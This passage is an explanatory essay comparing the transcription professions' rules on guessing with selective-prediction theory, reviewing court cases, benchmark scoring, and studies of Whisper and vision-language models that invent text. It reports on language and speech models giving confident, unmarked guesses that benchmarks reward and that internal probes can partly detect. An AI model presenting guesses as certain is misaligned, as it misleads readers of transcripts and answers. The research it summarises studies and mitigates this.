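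A new trial is slow and expensive, and witnesses may be unavailable or have forgotten what they saw. The defendant also can't count on getting one. In *U.S. v. Wilson* (1994), the Ninth Circuit required a defendant to show "specific prejudice" from an incomplete record, which is difficult when the evidence of prejudice may be in the missing part. *Ask an appellate attorney*, from SADO, Michigan's public defenders for appeals, warns that a missing transcript rarely benefits defendants and makes it harder to show that the trial court made a serious error.

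The problem is worse for a lawyer who wasn't at the trial. In *United States v. Selva*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a new trial because a substantial part of the record was missing and the defendant had a new lawyer for the appeal. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* describes a North Carolina case in which the lawyer could show that the missing pages covered the victim's cross-examination, but not what the victim had said. That defendant also got a new trial.

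These cases involved missing pages, which are much more damaging than a few indiscernible words. But a short gap can matter just as much if it falls at a crucial point, such as when a witness identifies the defendant.

The law therefore gives courts more reason to dislike gaps than silent guesses, because a transcript with many gaps may lead to a new trial. If the transcriber had guessed the missing words, the transcript would look complete, and the law would presume it correct until someone showed otherwise. The defendant's lawyer would have to notice any wrong guess, and might have no recording to prove it.

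This is a good reason to spend money on microphones and on people who monitor the recording, but not to guess at missing words. When a recording is unclear, the court loses the testimony whether the transcriber guesses or leaves a gap, but a gap lets the judges decide whether they can review the trial without it.

Courts may accept a transcript with its gaps filled in even when they know the recording is poor. In a 1980 Georgia case, *Knowles v. State*, a court reporter had worked more than 100 hours on inaudible tapes without being able to transcribe them. The Georgia Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, saying it was unreasonable to expect its judges to succeed where the reporter had failed. A year later, in *State v. Knowles*, the Georgia Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the record was now complete enough because it included a composite tape and the prosecution's own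 transcription of it. Judges who compared the two would have been listening with the prosecution's version in front of them, much like the people in Fraser's experiment.

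## How do the professional rules compare with selective prediction?

Transcribers decide whether to write down each word or leave a gap. Researchers have studied the same decision since at least 1970 as selective prediction, the theory of systems that may decline some cases, or "abstain", to be right more often on the rest. The theory includes a formula for when a guess is worth making, which we can use to calculate how bad an error would have to be to justify each of the professions' rules. The theory also suggests why language models guess so often, since most of the tests that developers use don't reward abstaining.

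### Coverage and selective risk

A selective system has one part that produces an answer for each case and another that decides whether to give that answer or abstain. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measures such a system with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The careful transcriber in the earlier example, who left 200 gaps in 10,000 words and made 10 errors in the rest, had a coverage of 98% and a selective risk of 0.1%.

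Error rate and coverage are each easy to perfect alone, since a transcriber can avoid all errors by writing nothing or reach full coverage by guessing at everything unclear. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore plotted the two against each other as a risk-coverage curve. The curve shows how the error rate changes as a system answers more cases, starting with those it is most certain about.

Suppose a well-calibrated transcriber has 100 doubtful words. They are 98% sure of 40 of them, 90% sure of 20, 70% sure of another 20 and 40% sure of the last 20:

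| Words written, surest first | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40% | 0.8 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 60% | 2.8 | 4.7% |
| 80 | 80% | 8.8 | 11.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 20.8 | 20.8% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. One is to set a maximum risk and maximize coverage. With a 5% limit on risk, this transcriber writes 60 words. The other is to set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. If the transcriber has to write at least 80 words, 11% of them will be wrong.

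Some employers of medical transcriptionists cap how many blanks they may leave. This is a coverage requirement, so a bad recording leads to more errors. Under a risk limit, a bad recording leads to more blanks instead, which seems clearly safer in a medical report.

### When a guess is worth making

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a third approach, which assigns penalties to errors and abstentions. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces this approach to Chow, who worked out the best possible trade-off between the two.

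Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Guessing is better than abstaining when this is more than 0, which means that *p* must be greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Rearranging gives the confidence threshold:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A 4-point penalty raises the threshold to 80%, and a 9-point penalty raises it to 90%. If there is no penalty, the threshold is 0 and guessing is always worthwhile.

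The transcriber's 100 doubtful words show the formula at work. These are the average scores under three different penalties:

| Words written, surest first | An error costs 1 | An error costs 4 | An error costs 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 38.4 | 36.0 | **24.0** |
| 60 | 54.4 | **46.0** | 4.0 |
| 80 | **62.4** | 36.0 | −96.0 |
| 100 | 58.4 | −4.0 | −316.0 |

The transcriber scores highest by stopping after 80 words if the penalty for an error is 1 point, after 60 if it is 4 points (a score of 46.0, compared with 36.0 after 40 words), and after 40 if it is 19 points. In each case, the next group of words falls below the threshold. The transcriber hears equally well in all three cases, so the difference in stopping points comes only from the penalty.

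### What the professions' own rules imply

By the same formula, anyone who uses a threshold *t* is treating an error as *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a right answer is good. The transcription company Atomic Scribe wants its transcribers to be at least 95% sure before they leave a word unmarked. That rule makes sense if an error is 19 times as bad as a right word is good (0.95 / 0.05 = 19).

Strictly, a transcriber there who is just under 95% sure writes the word and marks it as uncertain rather than leaving a gap. The 19 is therefore the ratio of the harm of leaving a wrong word unmarked to the nuisance of marking a right one. That ratio seems reasonable on average, but it is probably too high for small talk and much too low for a dose of insulin.

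The company's second threshold is harder to defend. Transcribers offer a marked reading only if they are at least 85% sure. This implies that a wrong reading does almost six times as much harm as a right one does good, even though the reader knows from the mark to check it. For a surname in an interview, a lower threshold would probably be more useful.

On AHDI's scale, right words earn nothing and a wrong guess at a critical word costs 3 points. If a blank costs *b* points, a guess is better for the transcriptionist's score when 3 × (1 − *p*) is less than *b*, or:

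*p* > 1 − *b* / 3

Everything then depends on the price of a blank:

| Points off for a blank | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100%, so never guess |
| 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0%, so always guess |

Having no penalty for blanks fits AHDI's ban on guessing, but it would also reward a transcriptionist for leaving a blank at the slightest doubt. Penalizing a blank as heavily as an error makes even a hopeless guess worthwhile. A penalty of 0.15 points per blank would reproduce Atomic Scribe's 95% threshold.

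AHDI probably intends reviewers to deduct 3 points only for avoidable blanks. If they do, the expected loss from a blank depends on how likely the reviewer is to judge it avoidable. Suppose a transcriptionist is 60% sure of a drug name and thinks there is an even chance that a reviewer would call the name recognisable, and so the blank avoidable. A guess loses 1.2 points on average and a blank loses 1.5, so guessing scores better. Asking a colleague, which AHDI recommends, would be better than either.

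These thresholds also assume that someone reviews every report. When reviewers check only 1% of the work, a wrong guess at a dose loses an average of 0.03 points, so even a clinician's mild annoyance at a blank can make guessing the better choice. AHDI could weaken this incentive by checking more of the doses, or by making sure nobody complains about a justified blank.

### How right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

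Language models face a similar incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Wrong answers lose no points, so the threshold for answering is 0. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain, just as a student should answer every question in an exam with no deductions.

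Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer containing made-up information.

The paper also explains where the guesses come from. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers choose their methods partly by benchmark scores, which favour guessing.

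*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives a real example. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

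They propose stating the penalty in the question. A prompt might offer 1 point for a right answer, -3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The threshold is the same if the prompt instead offers 0.75 points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Some exams, including India's JEE and NEET, already deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

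If a question doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, a cautious model will do well under some penalties and a bold one under others. If it does, a model does best under every penalty by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues want to add such instructions to the benchmarks that developers already care about. They argue that a few special tests for hallucination can't outweigh many mainstream ones that reward guessing.

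In the 2026 paper they tried this with four leading models from late 2025 and 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows each model's score without and with the safeguard:

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Score, with a stated penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
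| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, while one who used the stated penalty would adopt it for all four. The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. It doesn't show that accuracy scores made the models guess. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

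### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that a model can be wrong without guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions, and that a confident response may still be false. A penalty for errors won't make a model abstain if it is sure of a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true of errors the model is at least somewhat unsure about, but not obviously of errors it is sure are correct.

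Another objection is that real users rarely state a penalty. A physician doesn't tell a typist how many points to deduct for a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues accept this. They also accept that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess…". Their scoring therefore has no category for a reading marked as doubtful, which transcribers use routinely.

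Models may also fail to account for the penalty even when the question states it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

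The models hardly responded to the threshold, even though that result looks like caution. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that followed the rule would never abstain less when the threshold went up.

In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. Their choices still barely changed with the threshold. Two somewhat larger models did much better at this comparison, but raising the threshold had little effect on how often they abstained when they had to answer questions themselves.

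These models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Stronger models seem to understand the rule better but overestimate how often they are right. Newer models may have improved in both respects.

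Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty gives a model one fixed risk tolerance, and presents a method for teaching models to follow whatever target the user states. But trained caution can be fragile. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to at least 93%.

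### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some current benchmarks do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites Kalai and colleagues' argument, introduced a test of factual knowledge that scores a wrong answer below an abstention. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right one gains, which makes the confidence threshold for answering 50%. That threshold is better than 0%, but a transcriber who was 51% sure of a dose would still gain by guessing.

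The company updated the test in October 2026 and ran it on 86 models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which is easy to confuse with selective risk. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong has a selective risk of 5% but a hallucination rate of 100%. A model with 10 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a selective risk of 82% but a hallucination rate of only 50%. A reader would much prefer a transcript from the first model, despite its higher hallucination rate.

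The penalty carries little weight in the company's overall ranking. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the weights as of November 2026 as 10% for accuracy on this test and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. Together they still discourage wild guesses. A model that got half the questions right and abstained on half of the rest would gain on average from another guess only if the guess had more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. The threshold happens to be the same on AHDI's scale when a blank loses 1 point.

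### What transcribers and interpreters do that the basic theory leaves out

Selective prediction usually accepts or rejects a whole answer. Huang and colleagues, who are developing a score for transcripts with gaps, object that rejecting a whole utterance throws away useful partial information. For example, if a transcriber is 99% sure of each word in a 20-word sentence, and the errors are independent, the whole sentence has only an 82% chance of being right. A 95% threshold for whole sentences would discard all 20 words, even though each word meets that threshold by itself.

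Applying the theory to single words solves most of this problem, but it can miss omissions, because coverage and selective risk describe only the words that a system had to decide about. If a transcript of "had no episodes of unconsciousness" leaves out "no", every remaining word is correct, so the selective risk is zero. Anyone who measures risk word by word therefore has to count unmarked omissions as errors too.

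In the basic theory, an abstention also comes with no explanation. A confidence of 60% could apply to a word obscured by a cough, a name spelled by ear or a contradiction about which wrist to operate on. The professions' marks and flags show the reader which of these problems to deal with.

A bigger difference is that interpreters and live court reporters can often ask. In the basic theory the system gets one input and must answer or abstain. Suppose that asking costs *k* points and reliably produces the right word, so that it earns 1 − *k*. Asking then beats guessing whenever:

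*p* < 1 − *k* / (1 + *c*)

If an error loses 19 points and an interruption loses half a point, an interpreter should ask unless they are at least 97.5% sure. Asking also scores higher than leaving a gap, which scores zero, and this supports California's ban on gap marks in live reporting. At a conference, the penalty for stopping the speaker, *k*, may be greater than the one point earned for getting the word right. It is then better to leave the word out and tell the audience. This calculation only holds if asking gets the right answer, and in the fentanyl case the nurse asked several times and still got the wrong dose.

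The professional rules also require people to try to recover a word before they give up on it. Replaying a passage, checking the chart or isolating a microphone channel can lower a transcriber's whole risk-coverage curve, so that the same number of gaps leaves fewer errors, whereas changing the threshold only moves the transcriber along the curve. The safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' experiment is a modest version of this, since the model does extra work before deciding whether to abstain.

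### What the theory measures better

The professions' manuals say much less about how many errors a rule prevents and how many right words it costs. Speech researchers measure both. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, tested ways of stopping Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, from inventing words when nobody is speaking. They used 630 clips without speech and 430 with speech:

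| Version of Whisper | Clips without speech in which it wrote words | Clips with speech that it left empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 96.2% | 0% |
| Mild push towards silence | 24.3% | 7.4% |
| Retrained to stop more readily | 0.2% | 67.7% |

Anyone who looked only at invented text would choose the last version, which discards two-thirds of the real speech. Borodin and colleagues also propose a combined error score, which adds the invented words per minute to the deleted words per minute multiplied by a weight. The right weight depends on the use, so they calculate the score with weights from 0.5 to 10. AHDI could similarly publish how its scores would change with different penalties for a blank.

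Medical transcription companies could draw risk-coverage curves with fairly little extra work. A transcriptionist who leaves a blank could record a best guess and a confidence level, which the clinician wouldn't see. When the clinician fills in the blank, the company learns whether the guess was right. For the unmarked words, it would still need a second person to check a sample against the recording.

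With enough checked examples, the theory can also offer a guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes an existing classifier, a sample of cases with known answers and a risk limit. It chooses when to abstain so that the selective risk stays within the limit with a high probability that the user sets in advance. The method counts actual errors, including those the classifier made with great confidence, so it offers protection that a transcriber's own feeling of being 95% sure does not.

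The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the sample, and results can be poor when they don't. Moon tried a simpler method without a guarantee. It used each model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, corrected against known results. With a threshold of 50% and corrections from the same set of questions, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. Models left to decide for themselves, with the "I abstain" line, answered only 7% and scored lower overall. But when Moon applied corrections from one set of questions to another, with a threshold of 75%, the method scored worse than never answering. Similarly, a threshold tested on quiet dictation might let through too many errors in a noisy emergency department.

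## Do speech and page-reading models know when they are guessing?

Speech recognition systems and page-reading models copy from a source, so anyone with the recording or the page can check whether the model made something up. Researchers who look inside these models often find signs that a piece of text is a guess, but the models usually write the guess without marking it.

### Invented passages in Whisper transcripts

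For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews in which people described their lives or retold stories such as Cinderella. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The team transcribed every recording twice, five days to about a month apart, and looked for passages that differed between the runs and went beyond what the speaker had said. One person said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the April run, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in the May run.

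The researchers checked by hand and found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, since their method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs. They judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for example because Whisper had added violence, a made-up relative or a false health condition.

Inventions were somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%). Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses partly explain the difference. On average, 41% of a recording by someone with aphasia contained little or no voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Pauses can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in pauses is much larger than the gap in inventions.

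When the team retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same recordings. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because the researchers had selected recordings on which it had failed, but it led them to believe the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

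*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognisers on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of the files, and FunASR did so for 29%. Recognisers that match text to the audio moment by moment seem less likely to invent fluent text. Sayed and colleagues examined two of these, flagging transcripts that shared no four-word sequence with the correct text. Only 1 of 185 flagged transcripts from one system and 8 of 116 from the other were fluent inventions. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes in short sentences.

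Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that people download Whisper's large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. In Zolkepli's tests, this version wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of background hiss and 97% of 600 music clips. It wrote only a full stop for each of the remaining clips.

Other studies give quite different rates for large-v3. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40%, and Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report 87% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. The studies used different sounds and counted output differently. None of these rates is comparable with the 1.4% from 2023 either, because the 2023 recordings all contained speech.

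### How Whisper could write nothing

Whisper writes a transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, writes the one with the highest score. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, which finishes the transcript. If this token scores highest at the first step, the transcript is empty, which is the correct output for a clip of pure noise.

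In their null-token study, Borodin and colleagues examined why Whisper so rarely does this. They first checked whether its internal states differ between speech and noise. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers as it processes a clip, and the team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the clip contained speech. From the first layer of Whisper's text-writing part onwards, the probe separated 630 non-speech clips from 430 speech clips almost perfectly. It might do less well on other clips, because the two groups came from different collections and the probe may partly have learned to tell those collections apart.

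They also found that the difference affects the score of the end-of-text token. In Whisper-small, a randomly chosen non-speech clip had a higher end-of-text score than a randomly chosen speech clip about 84% of the time.

Even if the end-of-text token scores higher on noise than on speech, the model still outputs a word when any word scores higher than that token. Suppose the token trails the best word by 12 points on speech and by 3 points on noise. The scores clearly distinguish the two, but the model outputs a word both times. Whisper-small does roughly this on most non-speech clips.

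Whisper also has a separate no-speech token, whose probability software can read before the transcript begins. Borodin and colleagues compared several ways of using these signals:

| Method | Non-speech clips with words | Speech clips left empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged Whisper-small | 96.2% | 0% |
| Block clips with a high no-speech score | 4.3% | at most 10% |
| Run a separate speech detector first | 1.3% | at most 10% |
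| Block clips that the probe classes as non-speech | 0.0% | at most 10% |
| Retrain the end-of-text score | 0.2% | 67.7% |

The last method changes only one row of Whisper's output weights, the 768 numbers that determine the end-of-text score. Whisper's own no-speech score stops almost as many inventions and loses far less real speech. But the team used the same clips to choose the thresholds for the middle three rows of the table, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic.

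The researchers then tried the altered versions of Whisper on 600 new clips. The retrained version wrote words for 3.3% of the non-speech clips, down from 91.7%, but left out 33 spoken words per minute instead of 1.6. It wrote nothing for 8% of clean speech clips, 39% of accented ones and 43% of noisy ones. When an omitted word was counted as at least twice as bad as an invented one, unchanged Whisper had the best combined score of the five versions tested.

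When a transcript is empty, a reader can't tell whether nobody spoke or the system failed to transcribe an accented speaker. Court transcripts distinguish these cases with NO AUDIBLE RESPONSE and (INDISCERNIBLE), but Whisper outputs the same end-of-text token for both.

### Why the signal goes unused

Aparin and colleagues explain that Whisper's standard software discards a passage only if its no-speech score is above a fixed threshold and Whisper's average confidence in the words is below another. Invented sentences often have high confidence, so the software keeps them. Some also have an unexpectedly low no-speech score, which suggests that one fixed threshold won't suit every kind of noise.

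Some companies that use Whisper may not have even this filter. Many run it on general-purpose model-serving software, and Zolkepli points out that one such program, vLLM, has no setting for the no-speech threshold.

Aparin and colleagues pushed Whisper's internal states away from the pattern typical of invented text while the model ran. This cut the share of non-speech clips that got past the filter from 87% to 27% for large-v3 and slightly reduced accuracy on speech. Borodin and colleagues had less success with a closely related tool. A mild setting left invented text in 95% of their clips, and the first setting that removed it all made the transcripts of real speech useless.

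The effect on accuracy also depends on the recogniser. When Borodin and colleagues raised the end-of-text score in Canary, an Nvidia model, the share of non-speech clips for which it produced words fell from 79% to zero, with no loss of accuracy on speech. The same kind of change in OWSM, another open model, cut the share from 91% to 1% but raised its word error rate from 8% to 21%.

Developers can also train a recogniser on noise and music with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly this way. It wrote words for only 9% of non-speech clips, but it recovered just 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. It seems to have learned to write less often in general, much as a transcriptionist might if reviewers penalised wrong guesses but not unnecessary blanks.

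Zolkepli's remedy is to add training recordings in which a voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model has to learn when a phrase is in the audio. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these recordings, adding them reduced inventions in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best version wrote words for 2% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without a voice.

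### Questions that the recording doesn't answer

Some speech models answer questions about a recording instead of transcribing it. Even if they recognize every word, they can make up an answer when the recording doesn't contain the information.

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 376 questions about factual paragraphs that 40 people had read aloud. The paragraphs did not answer 235 of the questions, which were written to look answerable.

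The researchers tested Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, and a two-step system in which Whisper transcribed the recording and a text model answered from the transcript. A plain prompt simply asked the question. A second prompt told the model to say so if the audio did not contain the information:

| | Qwen2-Audio | Whisper plus a text model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented answers, plain prompt | 94.0% | 87.2% |
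| Invented answers, prompt that permits "I don't know" | 69.8% | 67.7% |
| Answerable questions declined, same prompt | 0.7% | 11.3% |

Permission to abstain helped both systems, but they still answered more than two-thirds of the unanswerable questions.

The team's earlier, smaller test with a synthetic voice gave much more encouraging results. When allowed to abstain, the two-step system invented only 2.5% of answers. This made it seem that the audio contained all the evidence a model needed and that Qwen2-Audio merely reasoned badly about it.

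To find out what had changed, the researchers asked the same questions about the same passages in a synthetic voice and a human one. The two-step system's rate of invented answers rose from 11% with the synthetic voice to 66% with the human one, while Qwen2-Audio's barely changed. Whisper made more mistakes with human readers, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey". It isn't obvious why the text model would abstain less when a worse transcript gives it more reason to abstain. But the result is a good reason to distrust tests that use only synthetic speech.

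Nesterenko and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2-Audio would answer an unanswerable question. The probe read the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Given one question the model tended to answer and one it tended to decline, the best version of the probe ranked them correctly 77% of the time.

A common alternative is to ask the model several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of guessing. With ten responses per question, this did no better than chance. For 92% of the unanswerable questions, all ten responses got the same verdict, usually because the model kept inventing an answer. The method that Koenecke and colleagues used to find text invented by Whisper would miss such cases. So would the safeguard of having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers conflict.

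The 77% figure is uncertain, and the researchers estimate a plausible range of 67% to 86%. Qwen2-Audio tended to decline only 25 of the 235 questions, and the researchers reported the best of the 16 probe versions they tried. Newer models may decline more readily.

### Reading a page or repairing it

Models that read scanned pages can make the same kind of error. Traditional text recognition software identifies the characters in each line by their shapes. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, write the text token by token as Whisper does, so they can also use what usually comes next.

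To test how much models rely on familiar spellings, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, swapped or shuffled some of the characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and made clean images of the results. The correct answer was the altered text. An English equivalent would be a page that clearly says "hydarlazine", which a model that relies on familiar spellings may transcribe as "hydralazine". A court transcriber whose witness said "Wastington" would keep the error and add (SIC).

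The table shows how much each system's character error rate rose, in percentage points, when the researchers scrambled the characters as much as the test allowed:

| System | Greek | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kraken (traditional) | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.9 | 10.6 |
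| Qwen3-VL-2B | 42.5 | 26.2 |

All five vision-language models did worse than both traditional systems in both languages. Reordering whole words had little effect, at most 1.7 points, which suggests that the models rely more on familiar words than on familiar sentences.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed how differently the models fail. On real Greek scans, LightOnOCR-1B, a vision-language model, had the same median error rate as Kraken, 4.1% of characters. But only the vision-language models sometimes repeated text endlessly, added formatting codes or put Latin letters in Arabic lines.

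Unfamiliar letter sequences may be harder to see, so the scrambled pages don't prove that the models were guessing. Karamolegkou and colleagues therefore used real scans and compared the probability of each token with and without the image. If a wrong word is almost as probable without the image, the model probably didn't get it from the page.

In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B relied less on the image when it replaced one word with another than when it made ordinary letter confusions. The opposite was true of Qwen3-VL-8B. So a fluent wrong word may be a guess in one model and a misreading in another, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

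Attempts to fix the problem without retraining gave mixed results. One method, which favours words that depend on the image, reduced errors for the Qwen models in Greek but increased them in Arabic. Another had no significant effect on these models in Greek but helped in Arabic. The team also had a language model correct the finished text without seeing the page. This improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but worsened that of six of seven in Arabic. Even where this correction helps, it adds more unmarked guesses.

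### Probes for reading errors

A model can misread a number on a road sign or in a drug dose and still produce something that makes sense. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads "50 mph" as "60 mph". The paper tests whether probes can catch such errors when two vision-language models answer questions about text in images and videos.

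The researchers averaged each layer's internal state over the words of the answer and trained a separate probe on each layer to predict whether the answer was right. They then let the five best layers vote. The table shows how often each method made the right choice, which means keeping a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 43% | 50% |
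| Use the probability of the answer's tokens | 67% | 66% |
| Compare five answers to the same question | 65% | 71% |
| Let the five best probes vote | 75% | 73% |

The prompt did worst because the models hardly ever used it. The probes clearly outperformed the other methods for Qwen, but only slightly for Gemma.

On most of the tests, the signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. Yao and colleagues think later training, which teaches models to respond as users want, may damage the signal in the final layers. If so, a model could contain useful evidence about its own errors that hardly affects the words it writes.

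The probes were also less accurate on unfamiliar material. One set for Qwen was right 76% of the time on the benchmark that supplied its training examples, but 54% of the time on the other three. Comparing five answers, which needs no training, was right 68% of the time on those three. Probes trained on the most varied benchmark were more accurate on unfamiliar material, at 67%, so a company that wanted to use probes on medical forms would probably need to train them on many such forms.

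### Inventions mixed into real speech

Tests on noise are easy to score because any word in the transcript is an error. A courtroom recording is harder to score because an invented phrase may appear between two correct ones. Borodin and colleagues excluded such cases from their study because a model would have to decide word by word whether to transcribe, and withholding the whole transcript would remove real testimony.

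For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) collected inventions of this kind from company earnings calls. They ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers on the calls and picked 3,611 clips on which the systems disagreed strongly. Annotators listened to each clip and marked any text that didn't correspond to the sounds. Depending on the system, between 21% and 44% of the transcripts contained an invention. The clips were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary calls would have far fewer inventions.

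Many of the inventions were short, polite phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". On average, ten phrases accounted for 55% of each system's inventions. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) found that searching for these phrases worked barely better than chance on Whisper's transcripts, presumably because people on earnings calls really do say "thank you". A language model that rated the inventions judged that more than a quarter severely distorted the meaning, even for the systems with the mildest errors.

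Jasiński and colleagues compared several ways of detecting which large-v3 transcripts contained an invention. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of inventions found with the share of flags that are right:

| What the detector uses | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Whisper's own confidence measures | 24% |
| The transcript alone, read by Gemini 3 Flash | 33% |
| Whisper's internal states | 62% |

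Flagging every clip would have scored slightly higher than Whisper's own confidence measures. The detector that used internal states found about two-thirds of the transcripts that contained invented text, and 58% of its flags were right. That might be accurate enough to show a human reviewer where to listen first, but not to delete text automatically.

In an earlier paper, *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a probe on one of Whisper's later layers distinguished good transcripts from invented ones with up to 93% accuracy. When Barański and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on their clips, it detected only 49% of the inventions. It is easier to separate clear successes from clear failures than to separate a mostly correct transcript from one with an extra phrase.

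The usable signal is therefore strong for whether anyone spoke, moderate for whether an answer is right or supported by the source, and weaker for whether a mostly correct transcript contains invented text. Extracting it requires labelled examples, and a probe may partly be detecting poor audio rather than guessing. Models also barely use this information when they write, so it is generous to say they "know" when they are guessing.

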